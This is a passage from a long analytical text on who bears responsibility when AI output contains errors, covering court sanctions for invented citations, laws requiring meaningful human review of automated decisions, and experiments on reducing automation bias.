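Like the loan clerk, a lawyer may have too little to gain from checking. Suppose checking 20 citations would take her 100 minutes and cost $500. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the filing contains an invented case and someone notices, a $5,000 fine gives her an expected loss of only $50. The fine would have to reach $50,000 before it alone made the check worthwhile.

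Some courts have concluded that small fines don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT to filings on behalf of an Alabama prison official. Two colleagues whose names were on the filings had not checked them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers and removed them from the case. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations.

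Checking one AI's work with another is no defence either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and run them through other AI programs to look for errors, but had not read the final text before filing it. Nearly all the quotations in his opening brief were invented. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read every authority they cite. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because the lawyers there hadn't noticed the invented cases either. The refusal gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, which is useful because, unlike the author, they gain from finding an error.

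English judges have also placed responsibility on people other than the signer. The High Court's 2025 ruling in *Ayinde* covered a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities in the documents, 18 did not exist. The court referred that solicitor, and the barrister in the *Ayinde* case itself, to their regulators. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes, and warned that judges would ask in future whether they had done so.

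The problem has grown despite these rulings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or suggested that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 1,200 entries by April 2026, about two-thirds of them from the United States. Many involve people without a lawyer, who have no professional licence to lose. The total doesn't give an error rate, because courts don't notice every invented case, and more people now use AI and look for its mistakes. But it shows that three years of widely reported penalties had not stopped people from relying on invented material in court.

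### Judges who signed

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors, including invented quotations. After Senator Chuck Grassley asked for an explanation, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI program. Both judges said their courts had issued the drafts before the usual checks.

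The judges replaced their orders, tightened their procedures and accepted responsibility in letters to the senator. They paid no fine. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves, not to judges, and people generally can't sue a judge over a ruling. The main safeguard is that the parties can read a written decision and object, as a lawyer in Neals's case did.

This safeguard is weaker when the other side can't afford an appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, probably with AI. The wife appealed, and the appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, but the judge faced no penalty. If the wife had trusted the order, as most people would, it would still stand.

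### When an organisation publishes the work

Nobody signs a chatbot's reply to a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page of the website which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

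In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

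This rule puts the duty to check on the organisation that can fix the chatbot. Moffatt didn't need to find the employee who had approved the chatbot, and Air Canada couldn't satisfy him by blaming one. He still had to bring a claim over a few hundred dollars, and most customers in his position would probably give up.

The consulting firm Deloitte also answered for its errors as an organisation. In 2025 it was paid about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian department responsible for employment on a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic, noticed that some of the report's references did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the court case in which Deanna Amato successfully challenged Robodebt's averaging. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded the final instalment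 of its fee.

No court was involved, so the department's remedy came from its contract. Deloitte did not publicly identify anyone who had failed to check the references. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. If so, they had not been based on the invented references, and readers might reasonably ask what they were based on. The department had also accepted and published the report without noticing the problem, although by then it should have known about the Amato case.

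### The humanities grants

In the most serious case, officials used a chatbot to help decide who would lose public money. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had helped choose them. One pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no answer and an explanation of under 120 characters. He later testified that he had not told ChatGPT what he meant by the term. One of the grants ChatGPT marked as related was for a museum's new heating and ventilation system.

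The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, had the legal power to end grants, and the termination letters carried his name, but the cost-cutting team had written and sent them. Scholars' organisations and individual grant holders sued. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional because they discriminated against particular viewpoints, and that the cost-cutting team had no authority to make them. She rejected the argument that ChatGPT rather than the government had classified the grants, because the government had chosen to use it.

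Automation bias may explain why nobody questioned the answer about the heating system, but not the cancellations as a whole, because the staff were looking for grants to cut and had asked a question likely to produce them. A more sceptical user with the same instructions could have found other grounds for cancelling. The ruling gave the grant holders a remedy against the government, but imposed no personal penalty on the men who wrote the question or the official whose name was on the letters.

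### What a signature can do

| Case | Whose name was on the work | Who faced consequences | Under what rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | A lawyer who had not read the citations | Two lawyers and their firm | A signature certifies a reasonable inquiry |
| The federal judges' orders | The judges | Nobody formally | Judges can correct their orders but don't pay for the mistakes |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline | The airline | Negligent misrepresentation |
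| Deloitte's report | The firm | The firm | Its contract with the department |
| The humanities grants | The acting chair | The government | The constitution, and the law on who may end a grant |

None of these organisations or individuals escaped responsibility by blaming the AI. When disputes have reached court, courts have had little trouble holding someone responsible for the AI's output. This is some evidence against the fear that generative AI creates a responsibility gap, although these were easy cases, because a person could have found the error by looking up a citation or reading a web page.

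A signature is most useful for the person who later complains, because she doesn't have to find out which colleague used a chatbot, and the signer can't send her to the software company. A signature is less reliable at making someone check the work. LoDuca, the Alabama lawyers and the Georgia judge all signed work that someone else had prepared, and each could assume that the other person had been careful. Adding another signature may make this worse, because each signer has one more colleague to rely on.

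Holding the signer responsible can also be unfair. A junior employee who has to approve 200 agent-written reports a day can't read them all. Her signature would mainly protect the manager who set the target, which would make her a moral crumple zone. LoDuca didn't have that excuse, since he had only a handful of cases to look up.

Even a conscientious signer may not be able to vouch for everything. A court can establish in minutes that a citation is false, but nobody can look up whether an analyst was right to weight farms by production. Cornelißen reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues consider a signature on a recommendation weaker evidence of independent judgement than it used to be. The farming cooperative's board would have received a competent report signed by an expert, and every figure could have been correct. The board would have discovered that the opposite advice was equally defensible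 only by asking which choices the analyst had considered and rejected.

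## Laws that require human review

A court can punish a lawyer for citing invented cases because the lawyer's name is on the filing. But a job application or loan may be refused without anyone's name on the decision, and the applicant may not know that software was involved. Several laws therefore require a person to take part in such decisions or to review them on request. The laws differ in what that person must do, and a reviewer can comply with most of them while doing very little.

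### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

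Under European regulators' guidelines, one click by an employee doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated, though it would on a literal reading. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A regulator still has to find out what the reviewer did, and a low override rate alone can't show that.

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far did not raise this difficulty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and 171 French drivers brought the complaint. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French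 regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

In an earlier Dutch case, Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its employees had looked at the evidence first. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' part in the decision was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualified them to judge the evidence. If other courts follow this approach, companies will have to prove that their reviewers have a real influence on decisions, instead of drivers having to prove the opposite, which is much harder.

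### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one company runs the software and another employs the reviewer. A German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was free to ignore the score.

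In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the credit agency could say that it had only prepared a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated. The data supplier and the clerk in the heating-allowance example had similar defences.

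Under the ruling, a credit score can count as an automated decision even if a bank clerk signs the refusal. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the judgment is easiest to apply to lenders like that. It is unclear whether it covers a bank that lends to a third of its low scorers. Human review at SCHUFA is also an incomplete remedy, because a reviewer there can correct a wrong entry but can't grant the loan.

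### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

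An employer might try to satisfy these articles with a warning on the screen, a short course and an override button. Skitka's students had a warning and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, yet both groups did badly when the advice was wrong. Article 14 requires conditions that make oversight possible, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control.

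Employers don't have to comply with any of this yet. The rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, and explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Standards could make Article 14 more demanding if they required evidence that overseers catch errors, or less demanding if they accepted a checklist.

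### Britain and California define the reviewer

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They allow most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give people information about a significant decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

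Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now has the same definition. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, explains how to apply the definition in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment. A reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the software doesn't count, because that work happened before any candidate applied.

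Most employers the ICO spoke to thought they met this test, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated in practice. In the ICO's example, software marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review every score, but she reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The rejections are automated decisions, even though she clicked the button. Only the hired candidate had meaningful human involvement, although the rejected candidate went through the same process.

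Suppose the system rates 500 candidates red. If the manager spends five minutes on each application, she will need about 42 hours. The employer could instead tell these candidates that it rejects them automatically, and review the decision for anyone who asks. If 5 per cent, or 25 people, ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take just over eight hours in total. Those 25 would get a far more careful reading than the manager could give all 500. The other 475 would get no human review, and rejected candidates often can't tell whether they have anything to complain about.

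Under this definition, the new safeguards no longer apply if a manager reads an application attentively enough to count as meaningfully involved. A candidate whose application the manager read but misunderstood may have less right to a second look than one whose application nobody read. The ICO's broader draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a statutory code of practice. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May.

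California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar definition for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must give people notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. For example, it need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the regulator dropped this, so most decision aids fall outside the rules. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

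A separate California law on health insurance is more specific. Since January 2025, it has allowed only licensed professionals to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and it requires them to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would struggle to show that she had considered either.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
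|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018; the EU is considering amendments |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in products |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Adopted; businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Services Act's ban on fully automated handling of complaints is also in force, but only for online platforms.

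Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to make clear that a company can automate a decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that national governments appeared to have dropped the change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations on a final text could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position.

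### What a reviewer is for

None of these definitions specifies what the reviewer should achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that legislators often add a person to make up for a weakness they see in an algorithm. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is to assume the combination will have the strengths of both, when it also has problems of its own, such as automation bias.

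Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles that a person in the loop might have, four of which are especially relevant to people who receive an automated refusal. The table shows how these four apply to the cleaner whose late wages cost her a heating allowance.

| Purpose | What the reviewer would need | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | The payroll record and enough time to read it | The share of wrong refusals that the reviewer catches |
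| Giving reasons | An account of how the software reached 78 | The cleaner understands the reason well enough to dispute it |
| Respecting dignity | Time to listen, and the power to act on what the cleaner says | Someone considered her circumstances before refusing her |
| Bearing responsibility | Authority over the rule or the threshold | The reviewer has to answer to someone who can impose consequences |

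A reviewer who is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. The best person to find payroll errors might be a specialist who never speaks to claimants. A sympathetic adviser could listen to the cleaner for half an hour without knowing how to read her record. A senior official could take responsibility for the threshold but couldn't look at every refusal. The jobs can also conflict. If the agency punishes the reviewer for mistakes, she may follow the score to protect herself and catch fewer errors. If she has to give reasons for a refusal the software has already recommended, she may look for reasons that support it.

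When a law requires only "human intervention", the agency can choose whichever purpose costs it least to serve. It might have someone with no power to pay the cleaner call her and speak politely, or have a technician confirm that the software calculated 78 correctly, even though nobody disputed the calculation. A person has intervened in both cases, but the cleaner still has no allowance. The law would have to give the reviewer the payroll record if it is meant to correct errors, or name someone who controls the threshold if it is meant to assign responsibility.

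Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state the reviewer's role and then regulate the whole system, including the software's design, the staff's working conditions and the surrounding organisation. They take examples from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have decades of experience with rare but visible failures. Wrongful refusals of benefits are usually less visible, so a benefits regulator would first have to find out how many occur.

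### Green's case against human oversight

Defining the purpose of human review more clearly won't help if people can't fulfil it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and the most demanding required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

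He thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A legislature worried about a flawed algorithm might refuse to allow it, but if an official has the final say, the algorithm seems safe enough to use. When it makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the official for not catching it, so the law can create a moral crumple zone. The sentencing case of Eric Loomis fits the first part of the argument, since the court allowed judges to keep using a risk score partly because they remained free to disagree with it.

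Green's evidence on human performance supports the claim that a law can't assume reviewers will catch a program's mistakes, but his conclusion goes further than that. Reviewers sometimes can catch them. The screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their program's mistakes because they had other information and a supervisor to support them.

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to explain in writing why it was suitable and provide evidence that any human oversight would work. The agency could not use an algorithm that violated basic rights or was untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. The public would then see the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

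The scandals described earlier suggest what this would achieve. Robodebt's designers would have had to publish their assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight, which any casual worker could have refuted. The officials who misled cabinet might also have misled the public, but they would have had to deceive far more people. In the Netherlands, a published list of risk factors would have revealed that the system used nationality. It would probably not have saved the families from repaying €12,000 over a €300 gap, because for years parliament and the courts tolerated the rule requiring it.

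Poland came closest to trying the second stage. Its Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have had a say in the job centres' program, and the government then abolished it. The need for approval may have ended a system that counsellors had been unable to correct case by case.

Advance approval is least effective against faults that appear later. The heating agency could have accurately reported that its software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers, and perhaps nobody would have thought to ask about late wages. The cleaner would still need someone to look at her payslips. An agency would therefore have to report its errors regularly after approval and keep a working appeals process. It would also need to collect evidence about its reviewers before approval, perhaps by running the software on past cases without acting on the results.

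Delaying approval can also do harm. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year and its staff get 8 per cent of them wrong, while new software with a reviewer would get 5 per cent wrong. Each year spent on approval then leads to 3,000 extra mistakes. An agency should have to show that the new arrangement is better than the existing one, but not that it is free of error.

### When the machine is more accurate

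These proposals generally treat a person's power to overrule the machine as a protection, but that power may do harm if the machine is much better at the task. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. As Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the doctors had reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the doctors 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

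If one of these doctors had to approve the AI's diagnosis in 100 of the very hard cases, and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53 cases. The reverse would be true in only about six. If she overruled the AI in a random half of those 59 cases, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 83 to about 60. Even if she overruled it in all six cases where only she was right, more than six needless overrides would leave the patients worse off overall. This agrees with the meta-analysis in which people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

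Microsoft's figures compare doctors with the AI and don't show how well doctors would review its diagnoses, so the calculation is only an illustration. A specialist might do better than a generalist, and real patients forget symptoms or refuse tests. But a gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone, and a law that required doctors to decide such cases independently would need a strong justification. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues similarly in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better.

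One reply is that people need a way to contest a decision, however accurate the machine is on average. The person affected often has relevant information that the machine lacks, as the cleaner did about her late wages. Contested decisions are also much more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. If 40 per cent of the people who received a wrong decision complain, along with 2 per cent of everyone else, the reviewer receives 276 complaints, of which 80 are justified. The error rate is 2 per cent overall but 29 per cent among the complaints. A reviewer who would make the results worse by second-guessing all 10,000 decisions could improve them a lot by reviewing only those 276.

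This supports human review on request more than human review of every decision. But review on request would not help the 120 wronged people who never complained, so the agency would still have to look for patterns of error itself. Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made a fuller case for a right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021).

The other reply is that some decisions should involve a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, and argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context. This is convincing for a prison sentence, or for a benefit rule with a vague term such as "regular" income, because there may be no correct answer to measure the machine against. It is less convincing for a diagnosis, because few patients would accept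 a much greater risk of a wrong one just to have a doctor make it.

A patient may still want a doctor to explain the AI's diagnosis, listen to her fears and help her choose a treatment. The doctor can do all of this without the power to replace the diagnosis with her own guess. If the patient mentions a symptom missing from the AI's input, the doctor should be able to add it and have the case examined again.

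## Which measures make people check

Under the AI Act, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but employers have to work out how to achieve this. Psychologists began testing remedies in the 1990s, and several trials from 2026 have tested them with AI. A remedy works if people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones. A trial that reports only the rejected wrong outputs can make a remedy look better than it is.

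### Holding people accountable

Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look at the evidence before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight simulation in 2000. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring software that also reviews earlier remedies, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

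*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments on students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to impose accountability on the pilots made no significant difference.

Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so telling them in an experiment that they are accountable adds little. Students in a simulator normally have nothing at stake, so telling them the same thing can have a larger effect. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been the more conscientious ones, who would have checked anyway. If so, making other pilots feel accountable would not necessarily reduce their errors.

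Pilots' accounts of their decisions were not always reliable, because they tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had never appeared. An employer who interviews staff to hold them accountable could therefore hear an honest description of a check that never took place.

*Check the box!* tested whether telling people they are responsible for a decision makes them check more. Ninety-three people used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it failed to recognise. Some participants read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale) but did not check significantly more. With only about 30 people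 in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Accountability had a better result in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable.

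Accountability can also make people rely more on the machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who report to others may expect those people to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. An official who must justify only her overrides has a similar reason to accept the output. It would be safer to ask her to justify a random sample of all her decisions, including those where she accepted the output.

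### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same kind of fallible aid as in her gauge experiment, and it gave six wrong recommendations. Before flying, the students received one of three kinds of training.

| What the training told the students | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's messages | 3.84 |
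| They must check the aid's messages | 3.31 |
| They must check, because people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the last kind significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the first. Perhaps the explanation made the instruction to check seem less like a formality. Even so, these students followed 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations. They also flew soon after the training, so the experiment didn't test how long the benefit lasts. In Pakistan, wrong advice still affected doctors who had received twenty hours of AI training.

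None of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong message gives a trained student something to check. When the aid gives no message, she has to keep watching the gauges while she works the joystick, and knowing about automation bias doesn't give her more attention. Training might therefore help a loan clerk question a bad score but do less to help a radiologist find a tumour that the AI hasn't marked.

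People may learn more from seeing a system fail. *Check the box!* cites experiments on process control in which people who experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. But they may then reject good advice too, as people did in Dietvorst's experiments.

Half of Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" with every message, right or wrong, so the prompt didn't indicate which ones to check. It had no effect on either kind of error.

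Working in pairs had no effect either. On average, the students missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed that share independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, so a pair should have missed about 0.6 of the six events instead of 1.85. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and each student may have assumed that the other was watching the gauges. A parallel study found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

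*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes an audit for hospitals that use AI, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Two people who wait for the same alarm will both miss whatever it misses. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches is sensible in this respect because it requires two people to verify each match separately.

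### Answering before seeing the advice

People who record their own answer before seeing the machine's have to look at the evidence, and if the machine disagrees, they have a reason to look again. Recording an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing people an AI's advice and an explanation, although people disliked the designs that reduced it most. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

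Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether giving their own answer first helps people notice that a system is breaking down (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Their 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. In fact, the researchers had chosen the AI's answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs.

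The participants got 81 per cent of the first ten recordings right but only 58 per cent of the last ten. On the last ten, those who had answered first scored 52 per cent and the others 65 per cent. Judging by the published averages and spreads, chance would produce a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time in groups of 24, though the pattern over all four sets differed significantly between the groups. The trial is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, but good evidence against a large benefit in this task.

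Participants who answered first were about as accurate at recognising heartbeats in their initial answers throughout, but they became less confident in those answers. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

Deferring to the AI was partly reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes their mistakes are unrelated. She would expect the AI to be right and herself wrong on 19.2 per cent of recordings, and the reverse on 3.2 per cent. So when they disagree, she would expect the AI to be right about 86 per cent of the time, and she should usually change her answer.

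Her mistake would be to keep believing the 96 per cent figure. She should have expected about two disagreements in ten recordings, but she would have had about eight in the last set. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, but this may simply have confused people.

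Asking people to decide first can also make them reject too much advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one experiment, people decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They followed it less than people who saw it from the start, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected some of its correct advice. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

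With such an accurate system, a small increase in wrongly rejected verdicts cancels the benefit of catching more of its errors. In 1,000 comparisons, the AI would be wrong on 75 and right on 925. If people rejected an extra 10 per cent of the wrong verdicts, they would avoid seven or eight mistakes. Rejecting an extra 0.8 per cent of the right verdicts would add about as many.

Some people also fail to do the task that is meant to make them think. In *Borrowed or kept?*, a trial of different ways of working with AI, 222 people had to write down their position and an outline before they could use the AI, but 50 did not produce an acceptable outline. A clerk with a long queue could type any answer just to see the system's answer.

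### Warnings

A warning is easy to display. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each showed a disease, based on whether it had more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. The table shows how often people misclassified images with that mix.

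| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| | 80 per cent of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20 per cent of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| Second (198 people) | AI can help reduce human error | about 30% |
| | The same, but AI can also be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| Third (243 people) | AI can help reduce human error | 35% |
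| | The same, but AI can also be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | The full warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. The results of their first experiment were in that direction, but the difference between the "20 per cent wrong" and "80 per cent correct" groups was not significant. The general warning worked well in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third. Across those two experiments, it reduced errors by about eight percentage points, but people with AI advice still made far more of these errors than people working alone.

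In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of those with AI advice said they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. On average, they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent, yet they still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations.

The researchers then switched the AI off and showed 25 more images. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning got 15 per cent of the critical images wrong, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not. Vicente and Matute interpret this as a sign that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. They may be right, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either.

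A warning can increase checking without improving decisions. In the hiring experiment, people who read that the dashboard could make mistakes opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information for the first job, compared with eight in the control group. But they did not choose better applicants, and there was little room for improvement because the control group picked about four of the five best.

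### Signals about the particular case

A signal that a specific output is doubtful can direct people to what needs checking, which a general warning can't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

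Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. This is one of the more encouraging results for any remedy, but we can't tell from the trial whether the benchmark figure helped or only the signals for each case did.

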